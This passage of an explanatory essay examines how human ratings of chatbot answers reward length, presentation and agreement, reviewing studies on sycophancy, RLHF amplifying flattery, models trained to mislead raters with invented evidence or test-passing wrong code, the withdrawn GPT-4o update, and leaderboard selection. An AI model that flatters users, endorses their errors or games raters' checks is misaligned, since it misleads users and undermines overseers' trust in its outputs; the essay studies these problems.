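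Together, the features nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the measures of what people said they valued. Neither set explained much. The model's identity and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The typical gap between the best and worst response in a conversation was 52 points, so length was one influence among many.

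Whether people seem to know what they want depends on how one measures the qualities they named. Chen and colleagues' text measure for "factual and informative" counts numbers and capitalized words, but a person can care about facts without caring about capital letters. So they tried two other measures. The first combined all twelve text features, weighted to predict how participants perceived each quality. The second used only other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the text. They then tested whether people who considered a quality more important also gave it more weight in their ratings.

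| How the quality was measured | Average extra weight from people who valued it more |
|---|---|
| A text feature chosen to match it | 0.00 |
| A mix of text features that predicts perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.85 |

The figures are in rating points per standard deviation of the quality, for each standard deviation of stated importance. The gap between the top and bottom rows held up in every check, while the middle row didn't differ clearly from either. When Chen and colleagues paired each stated priority with perceptions of a different quality, the average effect disappeared. People's stated priorities predict what they reward, as long as the qualities are measured by how other people see the models.

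But participants' perceptions aren't necessarily accurate either. Participants tended to perceive longer responses as more factual, and perceived factuality was linked much more strongly to length than to the count of numbers and names. Someone who values facts but judges factuality by length will reward length while believing that she rewards facts. Chen and colleagues didn't independently check whether the responses were accurate, so they can't say how often this happened.

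Concrete questions may reveal more. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their ranking of the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave it. People also differed in a fairly stable way. The average weight on length was 0.23, in standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and individual weights had a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, roughly nine in ten people reward length to some degree. Adding more raters from the same population won't average out this shared taste.

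### What people have heard about the model

A model's reputation can be another term in the sum, adding the same amount to every answer that carries the model's name. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* with 162 online workers in the United States. Each used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job, and turn sets of letters into funny phrases. Before starting, they read a page with the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read an accurate page, a third read about a stronger model than the one they got, so that someone using GPT-3.5 might expect GPT-5, and the rest read about a weaker one.

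Before typing anything, people who expected the stronger model rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, against 3.96 for those who expected the weaker one. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. This difference seems reasonable rather than biased, since GPT-5 is better than GPT-3.5 and the page was all they had to go on. After the three tasks, people with inflated expectations had lowered their ratings and those with deflated expectations had raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close, though they report no significance test for the remaining gap.

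GPT-5 scored everything that participants submitted. Better models led to better work, but the description made no detectable difference to quality. The description did affect how people worked. On the letter task, those who expected less from the model wrote longer messages, built more on its suggestions, and submitted phrases that were less like the model's own wording.

The paper's title goes further than this, as does its finding that the quality of people's work didn't predict how their impressions changed. Their sense of whether the model had met their expectations did predict the change, but that is also an opinion about the model, given by the same person in the same session, so a strong link is unsurprising. The quality scores were also noisy, which makes real relationships harder to detect. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another about the submissions, at a correlation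 of 0.30, and GPT-5 agreed with them no better. The experiment is good evidence that a description affects impressions, but weaker evidence that performance doesn't.

Prestige has only a weak effect on whether people accept personality readings, which seems to contradict Forer's view that people accept superficial readings especially readily when the situation is "prestige-laden". Bradley and Bradley (1977), in *Experimenter Prestige and Feedback Related to Acceptance of Genuine Personality Interpretations*, gave people their real results and found that the experimenter's prestige made no difference to whether they accepted them. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, found that people were equally likely to accept a sketch whether they were told it came from a psychological test, their handwriting or their horoscope.

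Not every null result here is convincing. In a 1967 experiment that Dickson and Kelly review, 24 students who were told a drawing test was valid rated their sketch at 4.29, and 27 who were told it was invalid rated theirs at 3.55. The difference was sizable but not statistically significant with so few students, and the researchers never checked whether the students believed what they were told.

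The two kinds of experiment also measure judgments made at different moments. Readers of a personality sketch can compare the text with what they know about themselves, while Morabito and colleagues found the clearest effect in people who had not yet seen the model do anything. The fair comparison is with the ratings made after use, when the gap had shrunk to an unknown size. Expectations probably matter most when there is little else to judge by, which is also when tone and length matter most. Arena's anonymous voting avoids much of this problem, but people who give a thumbs-up inside a product know the brand.

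### When length and confidence are good evidence

Length and tone, which this section has so far treated as presentation, are sometimes part of an answer's quality. The median response in PRISM was 57 words long, and at that length a longer answer may have room for more of what the person needed. The Compar:IA votes fit this reading. Being one standard deviation longer was associated with 45% higher odds of winning when the answers were shorter than the site's average, but only 6% higher odds when they were already long. Voters who liked length for its own sake would have less reason to stop rewarding it in long answers.

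Formatting can also help. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 experiments in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. If the pharmacist finds the sentence about months of funding because it's in bold, the bold makes the reply more useful to her.

When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the votes to remove the influence of formatting, the ranking agreed slightly less with each of the seven tests of model ability they used. On the broadest test, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. If formatting only biased the votes, the adjustment should have increased agreement. None of the differences was statistically significant, and tests of science, mathematics and coding may be a poor guide to which models give good advice. Still, the result doesn't support treating all the influence of formatting as bias. Better models may format more because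 they organize their answers better.

In the weighted sum, how well the scores track substance depends on how substance and presentation are related. The following figures assume many models that vary equally in both, the same weights of 0.2 for substance and 0.6 for presentation, and enough votes to eliminate the noise. If substance and presentation are uncorrelated, the scores have a correlation of only 0.32 with substance. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, the scores' correlation with substance rises to 0.69, which makes the leaderboard useful even though voters mostly reward presentation. If the more persuasive models tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.33, it falls to about zero.

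Whether a cue that raises scores is also a sign of quality depends on the cue. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, complex language went with higher quality scores, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, so complexity was a sign of accuracy. An assertive tone also went with higher scores, but it made errors harder for the crowdworkers to notice. A developer can give a model that tone with a one-line instruction, as the researchers did, without adding to its knowledge.

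## How agreement and praise affect ratings of AI answers

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user when an independent judge would not. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of it. Ratings are least likely to expose sycophancy when an answer concerns the rater's own views, conduct or work. The rater is then also the subject, as Forer's students were when they graded their own personality sketches.

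Vanity is only part of the reason. Suppose the pharmacist is 80% sure that her hospital can't enforce the clause in her contract, and she asks a chatbot that she trusts to be right about such things 90% of the time. If it agrees with her, the probability that it's right is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97%

and if it disagrees, the probability is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

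So she has a good reason to rate the agreeing answer higher, even if she doesn't want to be flattered. A colleague with no opinion about the clause would give either answer a 90% chance of being right. But her reasoning assumes that the chatbot reached its answer independently. If it repeats whatever she says, it's right only as often as she is, perhaps 80% of the time, yet she would think each of its answers was 97% likely to be right.

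When all voters read the same answer, their biases towards their own opinions partly cancel out, because an answer that takes one side of a dispute gains votes from people on that side and loses votes from the others. But a chatbot that agrees with each user gains votes from everyone. All voters then share a bias towards agreement, so collecting more votes can't remove it.

### Agreement in preference data

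Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence that preference data favor answers that agree with the user, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train reward models, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

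Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether it was chosen, though not always the best one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage, and favoring both truth and agreement only becomes a problem when the user is wrong.

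Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared two kinds of reply to a user who believed one: a correction with an explanation, and a convincing agreement. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so they had no belief of their own to defend. They also couldn't look anything up, and each agreeing reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows that people with no stake can prefer a well-written falsehood to a correction, but it doesn't measure how much worse the user who held the misconception would judge.

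Corrections seem to rate better when they include an explanation. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, preferred a reply that agreed with a user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred an explained correction to the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose agreement 45% of the time.

Newer models still give way to users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from those with no assistant training to the finished products. The earliest versions rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every later version did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Assistant training involves more than preference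 judgments, so these results alone don't prove that preference judgments are the cause.

### Advice about one's own conduct and opinions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on quarrels and whether they had behaved well in them. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

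On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's responses 0.46 points higher in quality (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66) and were more willing to return for similar advice.

Nobody knows who was right in those 800 conflicts, so some of the people who preferred to be endorsed may have deserved it. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum members had judged the person in each dilemma to be in the wrong. Their verdicts could be mistaken, but they had no stake in the conflicts. Participants, who didn't know the verdict, rated a reply that took the person's side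 higher than one that matched the forum's verdict, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

A friendly tone doesn't explain these results. One of the two experiments also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and their quality ratings didn't differ significantly. In the other, which was added after Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, half the participants were told that a person had written the reply. They rated it 0.64 points higher than participants who thought an AI had written it, but the label didn't significantly change how much the reply affected participants' view of the conflict.

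Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference for agreement in conversations about politics. In their preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 3,285 people talked with chatbots in three experiments that covered four political topics and four language models. Some of the chatbots validated the person's beliefs and others challenged them. People consistently preferred the validating chatbots, and chose to talk to them when given the option. Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the challenging ones made them less so.

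Rathje and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of a chatbot's facts from those of its validation. One-sided facts accounted for the change in people's attitudes, and validation accounted for their enjoyment. This is a problem for evaluations based on how much people like a chatbot. A developer could remove the compliments and get somewhat lower ratings without making the chatbot's selection of facts any fairer. Enjoyment ratings would also largely fail to identify a chatbot that gives no compliments but cites only the evidence on the user's side.

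Asking people directly about bias doesn't seem to help. In the same experiments, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues also found participants describing an AI that took their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This may be because people who are confident in their own view expect a fair source to share it.

Both sets of experiments compare agreement with opposition, so the difference in ratings could mean that readers reward agreement, penalize disagreement, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found readers often took neutral replies as implicit endorsement. An ordinary chatbot, with no instruction to agree or disagree, offers another point of comparison.

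### More agreement without higher ratings

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticized most studies of sycophancy for testing models without asking how people perceive them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested chatbots and also asked people how they perceived them. They used hidden instructions to give one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, different personas. The accuracy-focused persona had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. A mildly sycophantic persona had to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one had to agree even when it had doubts. The default version got no such instructions.

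The instructions hardly affected the model's score on a general knowledge test with no user opinions in it. All four versions answered between 53% and 54% of the questions correctly. But the versions behaved very differently when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain also gave each version 1,591 conflicts, described once from each side, and counted how often it told both parties that they weren't at fault.

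Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions (stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the four versions. Afterwards they rated on five-point scales how respectfully it had treated their viewpoint and how satisfied they were.

| Persona | Correct after repeated pushback | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Respect, compared with accuracy-focused | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-focused |
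|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the accuracy-focused persona significantly lower than each of the others on both scales, and 0.52 points lower than the default on trust. Neither sycophantic persona got significantly higher ratings than the default. The strongly sycophantic persona was 51 percentage points less accurate under pressure than the default, but its ratings were almost the same. With about 50 people per persona, a small gain in ratings could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of a large one.

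The default version may already have agreed with users enough to get most of the approval that agreement can bring. When a user stated an opinion, it agreed 72% to 80% of the time, on tests where 50% would be neutral. Its feedback on writing and mathematical work also changed when users said they really liked the piece. Where this feedback differed from what it gave when the user expressed no opinion, it was more positive in 95% of cases, compared with 90% for the strongly sycophantic persona and 65% for the accuracy-focused one. A developer who compares an ordinary model with a more flattering one might therefore see equal ratings and conclude that users don't care about flattery, even though the same users might give lower ratings to a model that was more independent than either.

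Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of questions and approval on another, so their experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. People discussing plastic bans never saw the accuracy-focused persona get something right that the default got wrong. They may also have disliked that persona's manner more than its independence, because it had to "skip unnecessary praise" and push back directly, while the sycophantic ones had to be warm. The experiment on warm and neutral replies to quarrels suggests that manner isn't the only thing that matters, but it didn't compare blunt disagreement with tactful disagreement.

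Independence did lower some people's confidence in their opinions, an effect that satisfaction ratings don't measure. This happened in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused persona, compared with 3.6% with the default. The evidence is a little weak, because the overall test across the four personas fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. People changed their opinions at similar rates across personas, in 36% to 39% of discussions. On a contested question, losing some confidence may well be a good result, though it can make the conversation feel worse.

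A second study by Naveed and Fain looked at work that someone else can grade. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the personas. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which persona had given the feedback. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between personas. The accuracy-focused persona's effect relative to the default was between −0.13 and +0.18 points, so any benefit from its independence was small.

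This result may reflect the task more than sycophancy. Complaining about headphones is easy, and all four versions had the same additional instructions inviting them to point out problems with grammar, tone and missing information, so even the strongly sycophantic persona had permission to criticize. Flattery could do more damage to a research proposal, where the most useful comment may be that the main idea doesn't work.

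### Disagreement that readers miss

One compromise is to disagree politely, as people often do. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which speakers who wanted to be both informative and kind called a one-star cake "not amazing". This works if the baker recognizes the understatement, but a reader may not notice it in a long chatbot answer.

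*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven language models respond to false statements embedded in ordinary requests. In one type of request, a student studying for an exam repeats a false statement and asks for search terms or resources about it. The models pushed back in 65% of responses to these requests, but they typically said outright that the statement was wrong in fewer than half of those responses. In the rest, they used phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The models mixed pushback with affirmation in 29% of all responses and tended to affirm first.

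The researchers then tested some of these responses on 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each person rated how accurate a false statement was, read a model's response, listed search terms they would use, and rated the statement again. One group read explicit refutations, another only indirect pushback, a third affirmation followed by indirect pushback, and the last affirmation alone.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered ratings of the false statements. After indirect pushback, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate only 28.7% of the time, and German speakers did so at almost the same rate. Explicit refutation raised this to only 46.7% in English and 43.8% in German. Responses averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback, so many people may have missed the correction while looking for search terms.

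Chinese speakers responded differently, changing their beliefs significantly only after affirmation followed by indirect pushback. Perhaps they read indirect criticism more accurately, but they were also better educated. With 300 people divided among three languages and four conditions, each group had only about 25 people, so this difference needs a larger test. The responses were also real model outputs, not edited copies of one text, so they may have differed in more than their pushback.

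The finding is a problem for tests that label each response only as "pushed back" or "agreed". If the pharmacist says that her hospital can't enforce the clause, the reply "enforceability can depend on the circumstances" counts as pushback, but she may remain just as sure. She also has no reason to rate the reply lower, because it didn't seem to contradict her. *Pushback in a Haystack* didn't measure whether people prefer softened corrections, but measuring beliefs before and after an answer can reveal a failed correction that a preference rating would miss.

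### How far the comparison with Barnum readings goes

Barnum readings and AI answers that agree with the reader are both about the reader and usually favorable, and the reader's approval extends to the source. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more when it took their side, just as Forer's students admired his test. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy, a belief similar to the claims in a flattering personality sketch.

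Approval can also be generic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to respond affirmingly whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. A chatbot that approves of every idea provides no evidence about any of them, just as a student's acceptance of Forer's sketch was no evidence about the student. The strongly sycophantic persona came fairly close to this, clearing both parties in 63% of conflicts.

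But unlike Barnum statements, the text around the approval can be specific. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". That reply would fit hardly anyone else. An evaluator who checked only whether it fit this user better than other people would rate it highly, even though it excuses a two-year lie.

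When asked separately about accuracy and uniqueness, readers of a Barnum sketch can sometimes recognize that it would suit anyone. There may be no equally simple question that reveals sycophancy, because the reply about the girlfriend is unique to the user, and users tend to describe an AI that sides with them as objective.

The comparison with Forer's sketch also fails because the sketch didn't assess anyone, while validation from an AI is sometimes deserved. A person who asks whether she was right to leave an abusive job may have been right, and an adviser who invents an objection to seem independent fails her. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models sided with the user in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the user to be at fault. Those posts can't show whether a model gives validation when it is deserved, because a model that blamed every user would score perfectly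 on them.

Their broader comparison, which includes ordinary requests for advice, found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. How much of that is excessive depends on which people the models are compared with. In a reply to a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they accept that the right human baseline depends on the AI's role, and that people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defend using strangers with no stake in the conflict as the baseline, arguing that many users see AI as a neutral outside opinion. They say it is an open question whether friends would be more or less forgiving than strangers.

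An evaluator can avoid some of this dispute by giving the model both sides of the same conflict, as Naveed and Fain did. Sometimes both parties behaved reasonably, so a model should sometimes clear both. But if its verdict usually favors whoever is telling the story, the evaluator can conclude, without deciding who was right, that the model's support means little.

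## What happens when models are trained or selected on approval

If raters slightly prefer flattery, the harm is limited as long as this only shifts scores. It does more harm when developers use those scores to decide how a model will answer, because each round of training starts from the answers raters favored in the previous round.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose that one in ten of a chatbot's answers flatters the user. Its developer samples two answers to each request, has a rater pick one, trains the chatbot to write like the winners, and then does it all again. The answers are otherwise equally good, and when only one of the two flatters, raters pick it 60% of the time. If p is the share of flattering answers before a round, the share afterwards is

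p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both answers flatter, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. The share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 12% after one round, 43% after ten and 85% after twenty, even though the raters' preference for flattery does not increase.

Developers can also sample many answers at once and keep only the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. Take raters who give substance a weight of 0.2 and presentation a weight of 0.6, and a model whose answers vary equally in both. Ignoring noise, the winning answer differs from the model's average answer by these amounts, in standard deviations:

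| Answers sampled | Presentation | Substance, if unrelated to presentation | Substance, if its correlation with presentation is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 100 | +2.4 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | +3.1 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

When substance and presentation are unrelated, selecting answers with these biased raters still improves substance, though it improves presentation three times as much. But the most persuasive answers may tend to be worse in substance, perhaps because they leave out caveats. In that case, the same raters select worse answers than the model would have given by default, and sampling more answers to choose from makes the selected answer even worse.

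Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Let U be the share of the model's own answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-n sampling changes the rate of any behavior by

n × Cov(behavior, U^(n−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. For large n, U^(n−1) is close to zero except for the very highest-scoring answers, so only the behavior of those answers matters. Flattery can therefore spread even if flattering answers score lower on average, as long as a few of them score extremely well.

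RLHF has a similar effect. In its idealized form, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger β means harder optimization. Say a model gives a good answer and a more persuasive but worse one equally often, and raters choose the worse one 60% of the time. A reward model that has exactly learned this preference scores the worse answer 0.4 higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives the worse answer 60% of the time, as often as the raters choose it. This rises to 88% with β at 5 and 98% with β at 10.

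Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a model endorse the mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the others. Optimization can therefore also reduce sycophancy if the scores favor corrections.

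The paper also conjectures, but does not test, that sycophancy grows more when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, since people may favor answers that share their own misconceptions. Arena votes and thumbs-up clicks both come from the person who asked. The paper derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so a developer would need to know which beliefs are false, and nobody knows that for a contested question.

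### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used tasks with an answer key, hid the key from the raters, and compared the answers the raters approved with the correct ones.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The models were small and are now long out of date.

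Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built from Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they gave the reward for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
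|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

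The dispute is over why accuracy didn't improve in the main experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut each passage so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passage. When they reran the training with Arena-style rewards, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when they switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and made some smaller changes. When they used the newer model with text still missing as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall.

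Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problems. The original team told them it had limited the reward models' information on purpose, to imitate raters who can't check everything. Chandna and colleagues consider this unrealistic and note that the original paper never mentions it.

The critique doesn't change the finding that raters approved more wrong answers. But a reward model without the passage can only score how good an argument sounds, so the experiment is better evidence about rewards that can't detect errors than about RLHF in general. A developer can fix this in a reading test by supplying the passage, but there is no equivalent text for the pharmacist's question about leaving her job. A reward model trained on people's reactions to such advice may be closer to the experiment's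 reward model without the passage than to one with it.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, is a well-documented case of flattery, and the company published two accounts of it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations also made the effects worse in some cases.

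The update did well on OpenAI's prepared tests and in a user trial, and both results favored its release. In the trial, OpenAI measured approval by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model had been trained partly on users' clicks too, so a bias in those clicks would have improved both the training reward and the trial result.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

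The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, published on May 2, says the model flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

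OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### Picking the winner on a leaderboard

A company can select for approval without training on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million Arena votes and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

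Some of what a company gains this way is luck. If 50 identical models each get 3,000 votes against equal opponents, each score has a standard error of about 6 Elo points, and the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives an estimate of about 11 points for the same numbers and points out that the error disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, which their paper puts at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The site's operators object that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily.

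The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but noise of that size can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

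Luck plays a smaller part in picking the best version when the versions resemble each other. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that picking the best of 27 related versions requires the same statistical correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions are. Luck can also produce winners on leaderboards that use answer keys instead of preference votes. On one such leaderboard, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighboring models were too small to be convincing, even if nobody had tested anything in private.

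A preference leaderboard can also reward presentation in a way that new votes don't correct. Suppose 27 versions are equally good in substance, but differences in presentation give their true Arena scores a standard deviation of 20 points. The most appealing version will be about 40 points above the average one, however many people vote. LMArena's plan to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive reduces the effect of luck but not this advantage. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every version's score and limit how many a company can test at once, which would at least let readers see how much selection had taken place.

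Arena's operators think it is useful to find the version that voters like best. If testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing," they told critics in a statement quoted by The Decoder. They may be right about a chatbot's tone. But when Meta's Maverick, a Llama 4 model, reached second place, users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good to them. The Arena version differed slightly from the public one and was "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

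Companies can also train on the requests and votes the site collects. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-like requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A language model judged those comparisons, and LMArena rejects the result as evidence about human votes.

### Selecting for persuasion

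Votes on advice rarely come with a measure of its accuracy, so they usually can't show how selecting for approval affects accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models.

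One method, best-of-n sampling, used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

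The average gain from selecting replies was only 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from. Uniform replies would also limit the effect of selecting for flattery, because best-of-n sampling can only exploit differences among the samples.

Selecting for persuasion also led the open models to make more factual claims per conversation. Instructing models to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to use storytelling or moral appeals. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers assessed 466,769 claims using AI and professional fact-checkers, and found an average accuracy of 77 out of 100. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

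People may respond to the number of claims, and a model that has to produce more of them may run out of sound ones, so the results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The experiments also rewarded models for changing people's opinions rather than for winning their approval. They therefore show what happens when developers optimize a human reaction that doesn't depend on truth, whereas approval depends partly on it.

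Models have since become very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

### Does RLHF produce cold reading?

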